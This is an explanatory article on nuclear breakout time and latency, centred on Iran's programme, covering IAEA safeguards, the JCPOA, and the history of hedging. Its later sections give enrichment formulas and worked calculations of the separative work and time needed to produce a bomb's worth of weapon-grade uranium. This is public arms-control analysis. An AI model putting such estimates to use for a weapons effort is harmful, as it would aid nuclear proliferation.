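# Breakout time, nuclear latency and the Iran nuclear deal

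## What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb, starting from the machines and uranium it already has. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb. Analysts and diplomats have used the measure mostly for Iran. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran reached with six world powers in July 2015, negotiators set limits on Iran's programme to keep its breakout time at about a year, the best-known number in the deal. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper for the US Congress, describes breakout time in those talks as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons, which is broader and less clear.

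### Enrichment, and why the first steps are the hard ones

Uranium in the ground is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, and 0.7% is too little for a bomb or for most power reactors. Enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so they can't be separated chemically. An enrichment plant has to exploit their difference in mass of about 1%, according to *Nuclear 101* (2025), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington.

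The usual machine for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge, a hollow tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, puts the speed at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers pipe hundreds or thousands of them together into a cascade, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before. Enriched product comes out at one end and depleted uranium, the "tails", at the other. Iran groups its machines in cascades of about 170, according to *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (2022) by Gary Samore, a former White House arms control official. Samore adds that the same centrifuges can produce reactor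 fuel or bomb material, and that mainly the connections between them change. A state with a working fuel plant therefore already has most of what it would need to make material for a weapon.

A plant that has enriched uranium to 5% has already done about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) explains this by treating enrichment as the removal of uranium-238 atoms while the uranium-235 atoms stay put. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. For those 7 to make up 5% of the total, the plant has to remove 860 of the others. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, from 20% to 60% roughly 23, and from 60% to 90% about 4. This is a simplification, since real plants lose some uranium-235 in the tails and effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but it correctly shows that most of the work comes early.

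Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). An SWU is an amount of isotope separation, much as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. The number of SWU needed depends on the amount of product wanted and on the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails, but not on the kind of machine. Machines differ in how fast they work. On Holdren's figures, Iran's oldest centrifuge model performs at most about 1 SWU a year, its newest perhaps 6 to 10, and a modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States about 50.

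In 2021 Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to calculate the work needed to produce one kilogram of 90% uranium. It takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67% and 18 from just under 20%. From 60%, very little work remains. Holdren estimates that uranium at that level has already had 97% of the work needed to reach the 93% that weapon designers prefer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, measuring to 90%, gets 99%, because Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 60% stockpile and needed only 564 more. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, and the difference between them matters little.

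Five enrichment levels recur in the Iranian case. The last column gives Samore's rough figures for how much uranium hexafluoride gas a state would need at each level to produce about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

| Uranium-235 | What it is | Work already done towards 90% | Gas needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None | 5,000 kg |
| 3.67% | The JCPOA's ceiling, in the range of power-reactor fuel (3–5%) | About 63% | 1,000 kg |
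| 20% | Fuel for some research reactors; low-enriched uranium (LEU) ends here and highly enriched uranium (HEU) begins | About 90% | 200 kg |
| 60% | The highest level Iran has produced in quantity | 97–99% | 60 kg |
| 90% | Weapon-grade | All of it | 40 kg |

"Enough for one bomb" usually means one "significant quantity", a measure set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27 to 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which no one can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in processing.

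George Moore (2025) argues in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is a yardstick for scheduling inspections and not, as many writers assume, the minimum a bomb requires. Inspectors have to visit often enough that a state cannot divert that amount between two visits. The agency's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, at member states' expense. The IAEA's figure therefore reflects budgets as well as physics. It may still be about right for a first bomb, or even low. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), expected that Iran, having never built a device, would need at least a significant quantity because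 some material would be wasted.

### Four ideas that people confuse

A good deal of muddled argument about Iran comes from sliding between four ideas that sound alike.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to turn its existing uranium stock into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, using plants that inspectors know about. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* states that the endpoint is an amount of uranium hexafluoride gas, not a finished weapon.

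Weaponisation time is the further time a state needs to turn that material into a working weapon. Estimates of it are much less certain, because outsiders can count centrifuges far more easily than they can judge progress on building a weapon. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that Iran would need about a year. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that it would take "several months", but did not explain his assumptions. Samore cites an Israeli intelligence officer who in 2020 thought it could take as long as two years.

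Adding weaponisation time to breakout time can overstate how long a state needs to build a weapon, because it could do much of the weaponisation work while its centrifuges are still running. US intelligence assumed such an overlap in 2015. It allowed a year for weaponisation, alongside a breakout time of a year under the deal, but estimated a total of about a year.

Sneak-out means making the material at secret sites instead of declared ones. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014), James Acton argued that American negotiators were worrying about the wrong danger. The IAEA had by then found six states in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear activities rather than openly diverting declared material. In 2006, Iran resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom to build the Fordow enrichment plant, which it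 declared only in September 2009, when Western governments were about to expose it.

The record Acton cites is hard to dispute, but states may have avoided open breakout because inspectors watch declared plants so closely. If so, the absence of such attempts is no reason to relax inspections there. Samore agrees that sneak-out would be safer for Iran than breakout, but doubts that Iran could manage it, because a secret plant takes years to build and foreign intelligence services have thoroughly penetrated the programme. In 2022 he expected Iran to continue what he calls "creep-out", a gradual expansion of enrichment in full view of inspectors. A state could also combine methods, for instance by making LEU at a declared plant and enriching it to weapons grade at a small hidden one.

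Nuclear latency is the condition of having the technology and knowledge to build a bomb without having built one, whereas breakout time is a length of time. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran was in this latent position and that only a political decision remained. Removing centrifuges lengthens a latent state's breakout time but does not erase its engineers' knowledge. A short breakout time is evidence about a state's capacity, but it does not show that the leadership is closer to wanting a bomb.

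Read from left to right, the table below is a timeline.

| | Before any decision to build a bomb | From the decision to enough weapon-grade uranium | From enough uranium to a working weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear latency** | Present, perhaps for many years | Still present | Ends when the weapon exists |
| **Breakout time** | Not yet running | Runs, at declared plants | Has stopped |
| **Sneak-out** | Not yet under way | Under way at secret plants, which the state may first have to build | Complete |
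| **Weaponisation time** | Not yet running | May start here, in parallel | Runs to the end |

### What the treaty permits and what inspectors do

Enrichment is not in itself illegal. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not expressly ban an enrichment plant, provided the state declares it, opens it to inspection and uses it for peaceful purposes. A state may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Inspectors check a state's declarations by comparing a plant's records with what is there and taking samples for laboratory analysis, and they rely on seals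 and cameras between visits. They look for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared plants, and secret activity elsewhere in the country, which is much the hardest to find. This work depends on access, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

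Plutonium, the other possible bomb material, mattered less in Iran because the country had no plant for separating it from spent reactor fuel. The reactor at Arak, which might have supplied it, was also years from completion before the deal.

### Time to notice and time to act

Whether a breakout time of three months is long enough depends on how soon somebody would notice a breach and what they could then do. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, made this point shortly before the 2015 deal in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He proposed treating the required breakout time as the sum of the time needed to detect a breach and the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance.

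Heinonen estimated that if Iran made no effort to hide a breach, inspectors would notice within about two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's Board of Governors would need another week or two to take formal action, such as referring the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors would have to rely on environmental samples, which pick up traces of nuclear material. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round to confirm them at least another month. Heinonen estimated that the terms then under discussion would give a breakout time of only seven or eight months, and that a concealed breach would leave three or four months to act. Disputes over whether Iran had committed a breach could take up some of that time.

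The IAEA applies similar reasoning in its routine work. It estimates how quickly a state could convert each kind of material into metal bomb components if everything else were ready. The estimates are one to three weeks for pure compounds of HEU and three to twelve months for LEU. The shorter the estimate, the sooner inspectors need to detect a diversion.

A long breakout time can also discourage a state from trying to build a weapon. If the state expects inspectors to catch it many months before breakout is complete, it knows it would face sanctions or air strikes before it had a weapon to deter them. Samore calls this period a "window of vulnerability", and it lasts beyond the breakout time because the state still has to make a weapon. Davenport and Masterson therefore warn that governments that treat the end of breakout as the last moment to act may talk themselves into a military strike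 while there is still time for other options.

Breakout time can fairly be criticized for leaving out the months of work that follow enrichment, but those months are also harder for outsiders to respond in. An enrichment plant is large and fixed in place. Once the enriched gas has left it, a state can move the material to an unmonitored site and continue with work that is easier to hide. That is a decent reason to end the measurement at the last point where outsiders can see clearly, provided nobody reads it as the time needed to build a bomb.

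Breakout time also looks more alarming than it should because it assumes a single bomb. A state is unlikely to abandon the NPT for one untested weapon, and producing enough material for several would take longer.

Very short breakout times can be shorter than the time needed to detect a breach. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to break out, which is less than the two weeks Heinonen allowed for noticing a breach that Iran had not tried to hide. The comparison can't be made for a secret plant, because nobody outside knows when the work began. The one-year estimate behind the JCPOA covered only declared facilities, even though the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones.

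## From nuclear latency to a countdown, 1970s to 2012

Analysts were estimating how many months a state would need to build a bomb long before anyone applied the idea to Iran. At first the concern was plutonium, which forms in the uranium fuel of any ordinary reactor and can be chemically extracted from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a state could come within days or hours of a weapon without breaking the rules on nuclear trade. Inspectors looked for diversion, meaning declared material that had gone missing. A state that separated plutonium to use as reactor fuel, declared all of it and kept it in storage was diverting nothing. Its supply agreements also did not forbid it to design a bomb and test the non-nuclear parts in the meantime.

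Wohlstetter pointed out that under the export rules of the 1970s, a country with no nuclear weapons could legally get closer to exploding one than the United States had been in the spring of 1947. At that time the Americans kept their few plutonium bombs in pieces and had no trained team to assemble them, yet the world regarded the United States as the only nuclear power. Wohlstetter estimated that turning stored plutonium oxide into metal would take no more than a week, in a facility costing about $1.4 million. The United States had itself shipped 104 kg of separated plutonium and 697 kg of highly enriched uranium to Japan between 1968 and 1976, and three to four times as much to West Germany.

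Wohlstetter worried that civilian programmes were leaving countries with less to do to get a bomb, so that a smaller push would be enough to make them build one. He was not predicting the rush to the bomb that scientists had forecast since 1945, when the chemist Harold Urey expected half a dozen new nuclear states in as little as five years. Wohlstetter thought those scientists had gone wrong by assuming that any country able to build a bomb would want one.

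The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's account of India's nuclear programme contains something close to a countdown. India was separating plutonium by 1965, before it had any power reactors running. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, said that India could make a bomb in eighteen months. By the spring of 1966 some Indians were saying six months, and in 1974 India exploded a device. Wohlstetter disliked the common phrase "preserving the option", since a sovereign government always has the option. Through one programme after another, India had reduced what she called the "critical time", without having to announce, or perhaps even make, a decision to build a bomb. Breakout time is a narrower version of the same quantity.

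### The inspectors' timetable

The IAEA's job was the "timely detection" of diversion, but for years nobody had defined "timely". In 1977 an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*), and they have lasted. The figures are based on the IAEA's conversion times, its estimates of how fast a state could turn each material into metal bomb parts, excluding transport and final assembly. For each material the IAEA then sets a "timeliness goal", the longest it is willing to let a sudden diversion go unnoticed.

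| Material the state starts from | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or HEU | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Where the agency has satisfied itself that a country has no hidden nuclear material, it may allow longer.

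Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, checked the table's top row against the making of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. He estimated that the Oak Ridge plant had not made enough uranium for the bomb until the middle of July, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. If moving the metal took two days, Los Alamos must have made those parts in nine days or less, so seven to ten days looks about right. The one-month goal is harder to defend. It is longer than the conversion time, so a state could have its parts ready before an inspector was due. In Cochran's view, it is also far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would barely have time to write a report for its board. In practice, tight budgets and reluctant member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals.

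Iran would later fall in the bottom row, which gives the same range for every state regardless of its equipment. Centrifuges made that range much less useful. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller as saying that a plant using gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, needs months to settle after a change in what it produces, while a centrifuge plant needs hours. A government could therefore take over its own inspected fuel plant, rearrange it and begin making weapon-grade uranium with little delay. It could also hide a centrifuge plant, because one able to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year might cover only about 500 square metres. To make a useful estimate for such a state, an analyst has to know how many centrifuges and how much uranium it has.

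### Who counts as latent

Political scientists began studying the subject seriously somewhat later, and their estimates of the number of latent states ranged from 34 to as many as 69. The lowest estimate, from 1984, was based on ten indicators of industrial capacity, including steel production and the supply of chemists. A later, similar index gave its highest score for 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make bomb material.

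In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) replaced the indicators with a simple test. They counted a state as latent if it had at least one working plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium, because getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. They searched the public record on all 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build weapons, and 21 had built at least one plant in secret.

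The test is generous enough to count a Yugoslav laboratory that could separate only small amounts of plutonium the same as a commercial plant in Japan. Matthew Fuhrmann addressed this in a later book by distinguishing "partial" latency, the ability to make gram quantities in a laboratory, from "full" latency, the ability to make enough for at least one bomb. According to Sverre Lodgaard's note on the book, thirteen countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency and another ten acquired nuclear weapons.

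A count of nuclear plants leaves out what a government intends to do with them. *Never Say Never Again* (2002), by the Israeli scholar and official Ariel Levite, studied states that had backed away from nuclear weapons. Levite argued that some of them were engaged in "nuclear hedging", now the usual term, more than they were giving up the bomb. They kept, or wanted to appear to keep, a workable option to build one within weeks to a few years. Japan was the leading example. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) is a historical study that sorts the states that have considered a bomb by the route each took. It divides hedgers by how near they are to a decision. A technical hedger has the technology but no particular plan to build a bomb. An insurance hedger would build one if a threat grew or an ally withdrew its support. A hard hedger has worked on the weapon itself but holds off from the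 last steps for political reasons. Iran after 2003 fits this last category fairly well.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) treats the same capability as a bargaining tool. It compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, each of which used the prospect of a bomb to get concessions from a great power. More capability did not always bring more leverage, because a state with very little can't make its threat believable and a state with a great deal struggles to convince others it will stop. The best position is around the point where a state is becoming able to make bomb material. If Volpe is right, a shrinking breakout time helps a government in negotiations only until the other side starts to doubt that any deal would hold.

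### Does latency deter an attack or invite one?

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that a smart state would develop the capability to build a bomb and stop there, because "that is the best deterrence" (quoted by Fuhrmann in War on the Rocks). The reasoning is that an attacker has to consider how the victim might respond. A latent state might finish a bomb during a long war, or build one after a short war to prevent another. Sceptics hold that a weapon that does not exist cannot deter anyone. The Belfer Center's *The Hedge Between* set out to investigate this conflict in the research. Others argue that latency can provoke an attack, because a rival may strike early if it expects a bomb later. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

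Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the two effects against each other. They took every ordered pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether the first had started a militarised dispute with the second, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They added latency to an existing statistical model of such disputes. Latent states were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute, with the other variables held at their averages. This result held when they also accounted for states actively seeking weapons. Latent states also looked 77% more likely to start disputes, but that effect disappeared after the same adjustment. They called their results far from definitive and described them as a correlation.

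Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark re-examined the question in 2017 with a different design, counting only violent disputes, and found no significant relationship between nuclear latency and being targeted. Both results could hold, since latency might discourage threats and naval manoeuvres without preventing attacks, although such a deterrent would be of little use.

Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) finds that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but also sets off conflict and arms races. To get closer to cause and effect, its statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, examines how deadly disputes, international crises, other states' foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments change when a state first becomes latent. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a research company's summary of a talk by Fuhrmann, identifies restraint as the deciding factor. Latent states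 that hold back tend to gain, while those openly pursuing weapons meet entrenched opposition and risk a preventive strike. In the 2015 paper, by contrast, a target's pursuit of weapons had no detectable effect on how often other states started disputes with it.

In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) named three conditions for latent deterrence to succeed: the state must be able to make bomb material, it must be able to reassure others that it is not set on arming, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are the best placed to meet them. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran plainly had the means to make bomb material but lacked the ability to reassure others.

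That qualification matters more than the 40% figure. Most pairs of states in any year were never going to fight, and raids on nuclear plants are so rare that they barely affect an average taken over half a century. For a state whose enemies already believe it wants a bomb, the case evidence is a better guide than such an average, and it suggests danger, particularly where the rival has the aircraft to attack and thinks time is running out.

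### North Korea, the usual precedent

Open breakout has happened at most once. In *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran* (2014), the security researcher Jim Walsh names North Korea as the only country in nearly seventy years to have broken out and built a bomb.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Inspectors started work there in 1992 and within months found that it was hiding part of its past production of nuclear material, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor at Yongbyon and left some 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, in storage under inspection.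 The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. That December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and sent the inspectors home. It declared itself out of the treaty in January 2003, reprocessed the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The last part of the North Korean case fits the definition well, because the plant was declared, the material was under seal, and the world knew at once. The earlier events do not fit. The crisis began with concealed plutonium and ended with an accusation of concealed enrichment, which is why Acton could count North Korea among the states that had hidden their violations. Because the material was plutonium, the pace depended on how fast one plant could reprocess the fuel rods, so the case can't be used to check estimates for centrifuges.

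The North Korean case is more instructive about the time to respond. Three years and nine months passed between the withdrawal and the test, far longer than any breakout time discussed for Iran, and nobody stopped it. Walsh points to China, a nuclear-armed neighbour and ally of a kind Iran does not have. North Korean artillery within range of Seoul must also have weighed on anyone considering an attack. Heinonen adds detection time to response time, which assumes that some response will work if it starts early enough. In North Korea's case, it is hard to say how many months would have been enough.

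### Iran's programme comes into view

In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran replied that it had no duty to declare Natanz until six months before nuclear material arrived there. It had a case that building the plant without declaring it was within the rules, and Wohlstetter had warned that states could move closer to a bomb without breaking them. But inspectors later established that Iran had already broken the rules by secretly enriching small amounts of uranium at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

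Iran had also run a weapons programme alongside its enrichment work. American officials and the IAEA concluded that the programme aimed to build an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its core, and to make it small enough for Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Iran halted the programme in late 2003, according to US assessments summarised by the Congressional Research Service. The IAEA set out its evidence in an annex to a November 2011 report. According to the Arms Control Association, the annex describes attempts to turn uranium compounds into metal and shape it for a bomb, development of a detonator, and studies of fitting a warhead to the missile. The agency thought that some work might have continued after 2003, though no longer as an organised programme.

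The US intelligence community published its judgement on the halt in December 2007. It surprised people because the same agencies had said two years earlier that Iran was determined to build a bomb. Much of the argument that followed was about a footnote, which defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the declared plant at Natanz, which was growing. The halt was therefore a reason to think that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, but not that it was becoming less able to build one. With no active weapons programme to follow, outsiders watched what they could measure, the plant at Natanz, which inspectors were reporting on every few months.

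Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed it in 2006. The UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop, then imposed sanctions. Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz by November 2007 and around 9,000 running by late 2012, nearly all of them first-generation IR-1s. The plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, was smaller, with room for about 3,000. That is too few to keep a power reactor in fuel but enough to make material for about one bomb a year, and the rock above would protect them from most air attacks.

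In February 2010 Iran also began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying that it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The need was real, since talks on buying the fuel abroad had broken down. But the new stockpile greatly shortened breakout time, because uranium at 20% needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. At the end of 2011 Iran began moving this work, which produced its most highly enriched uranium, to Fordow, its best-protected plant.

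James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, which left room to influence them. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted to set Iran a limit. At the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, he held up a cartoon of a round bomb and drew a red line across it just below the fuse. The percentages on the drawing marked progress towards a bomb, though some viewers took "90%" for the enrichment level of weapon-grade uranium. They match the shares of enrichment work fairly closely, with 70% standing for low-enriched uranium and 90% for a full stock enriched to 20%. Netanyahu said Iran would finish the 20% stage by the following spring or summer and would then be a few months or even weeks from having enough material for its first bomb.

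Netanyahu said the line had to be drawn at enrichment because Iran's enrichment plants were large and visible, whereas it could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which no intelligence service could count on finding. Supporters of breakout time give the same reason for measuring the time needed to produce the material but not the time needed to build the weapon. Netanyahu used this reasoning to decide when to threaten force.

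Iran never crossed Netanyahu's line. By August 2012 it had produced about 189 kg of 20% uranium gas, but it had set aside roughly half for conversion into reactor fuel and kept the remaining stock below the amount needed for a bomb. Just before the interim deal of November 2013, the stock was about 200 kg, which the Arms Control Association describes as nearly enough for one weapon. By then Iran also had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen bombs if enriched further. Netanyahu's line did not cover the centrifuges or the low-enriched uranium, and breakout time had fallen to two or three months.

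## How a breakout time is calculated

The two or three months that analysts quoted for Iran in 2013 came from a short calculation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) names its main inputs: the capacity of a country's enrichment plants, the mass of its uranium hexafluoride stock, and the share of uranium-235 in that stock. For years the IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran gave outsiders the size of the stock and the number of centrifuges. Analysts had to assume the rest, including how much work each centrifuge does, how long a plant stands idle while its operators rearrange it, and how much uranium a bomb takes. They disagree mostly about these assumptions and hardly at all about the mathematics.

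### Mass balance and separative work

An enrichment plant takes in feed and turns out product and tails. Let F, P and W stand for the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and x with the matching subscript for the share of uranium-235 in each. What goes in must come out, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235:

$$F = P + W$$

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

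$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}$$

The mass balance gives the amount of feed but not the amount of effort. For that, engineers assign a value to each kilogram of uranium according to its enrichment:

$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

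$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

V has no units, so S is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. MIT's teaching note *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that S is defined this way to make it proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and so to the machinery and energy required. An ideal cascade never mixes two streams of different enrichment, since mixing would undo separation already done.

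These are the values for the cases below.

| Uranium-235 | V(x) |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (tails) | 5.771 |
| 0.711% (natural uranium) | 4.869 |
| 3.67% | 3.028 |
| 20% | 0.832 |
| 60% | 0.081 |
| 90% | 1.758 |

The last step turns work into time. If a state has N centrifuges that each perform s SWU a year, then

$$\text{breakout time} = \text{set-up time} + \frac{S}{N \times s}$$

Confusion over units causes many mistakes in breakout calculations. Iran's stocks are often quoted in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, but only about 68% of that mass is uranium. Centrifuge output can also be given in SWU of uranium or SWU of hexafluoride, and the hexafluoride figure is about 50% higher for the same machine.

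### Starting from natural uranium

Suppose a state enriches natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 and leaves 0.3% in the tails. Each kilogram of product needs 0.897 ÷ 0.00411 = 218 kg of feed, of which 217 kg leave as tails. The separative work is 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium. Producing that much therefore takes about 5,400 SWU and 6,060 kg of natural uranium, or nearly nine tonnes as gas. Samore's rough figure of 5,000 kg of gas, quoted earlier, would not be enough, because that much gas contains only about 24 kg of uranium-235, less than a significant quantity even before the plant loses any in the tails.

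A civilian enrichment plant does far more work than this. A large power reactor needs about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, and Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, put the enrichment work for it at 120,000 SWU, which matches the formula's result. A plant sized to fuel one such reactor could produce a significant quantity about every sixteen days, even starting from natural uranium.

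The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, and the choice is a trade between uranium and effort.

| Tails | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU per significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 kg | 227 | 6,300 |
| 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 | 5,400 |
| 0.4% | 288 kg | 170 | 4,700 |

A state that was in a hurry and had plenty of uranium would accept richer tails, because this reduces the separative work needed. Different assumptions about tails are one reason published figures for the same task differ. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute used about 5,000 SWU per bomb and an Iranian study used 6,000, and both figures are valid.

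### Starting from the limits of the 2015 deal

The JCPOA let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67% and enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. The gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Since that isn't enough for a bomb, Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to make up the difference. The calculation has two parts, one for the stockpile and one for the natural uranium, and assumes tails of 0.3% in both.

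| Feed | 90% uranium produced | SWU per kg | Total SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202.8 kg of uranium at 3.67% | 7.6 kg | 69 | 526 |
| Natural uranium | 20.2 kg | 193 | 3,889 |
| Both | 27.8 kg | | 4,415 |

At 0.9 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s perform 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing the required 4,415 SWU by that rate gives 0.97 of a year, or 11.6 months. Rearranging the plant adds a couple of weeks, bringing the total to roughly twelve months.

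This result matches the official figure, but partly by luck. The calculation assumes that Iran would not reinstall the thousands of centrifuges it had put into storage, and that its cascades were ideal, which they were not. Reinstalling centrifuges would shorten the breakout time, and real-world losses would lengthen it by a similar amount.

### Starting from 60%

From 2021 Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. To enrich this to 90%, with tails at 20%, a plant needs 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75 kg of feed per kilogram of product. The work per kilogram of product is 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or 2.24 SWU. A significant quantity therefore takes 49 kg of uranium at 60% and about 62 SWU, just over 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The state can also reuse the tails, which are still enriched to 20%.

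A cascade of 170 IR-6 centrifuges, at about 6 SWU each, performs around 1,020 SWU a year. One cascade would finish the enrichment in 22 days, and three would finish it in about a week. Even the 5,060 old IR-1s that the deal allowed would need five days. *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) gives a time of "a few weeks" with only a few advanced cascades, which is consistent with these figures once some set-up time is added.

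Iran's breakout time was estimated at zero because of the definition used. The IAEA's threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235 applies to uranium enriched to 20% or more. Iran had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained nearly 26 kg of uranium-235, so by that standard it already had enough for a bomb without further enrichment. Analysts who require 90% enrichment calculate a breakout time of days or weeks from the same stock.

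### What moves the answer

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the JCPOA case, which has 11.6 months of enrichment. The table excludes set-up time except where stated.

| Assumption changed | Months |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Each IR-1 performs 0.66 SWU a year | 15.9 |
| Each IR-1 performs 1.0 SWU a year | 10.5 |
| Each IR-1 performs 1.3 SWU a year | 8.1 |
| Tails at 0.2% | 13.5 |
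| Tails at 0.4% | 10.4 |
| A tenth of the machines break at the start | 12.9 |
| The plant stands idle for a month during reconfiguration | 12.6 |
| A bomb needs 25 kg of 90% uranium instead of 27.8 kg | 10.2 |
| Iran has no enriched stock | 14.1 |
| Iran reinstalls two cascades of stored IR-1s every month | 9.0 |
| Iran starts 1,000 stored IR-2m machines after three months | 7.8 |

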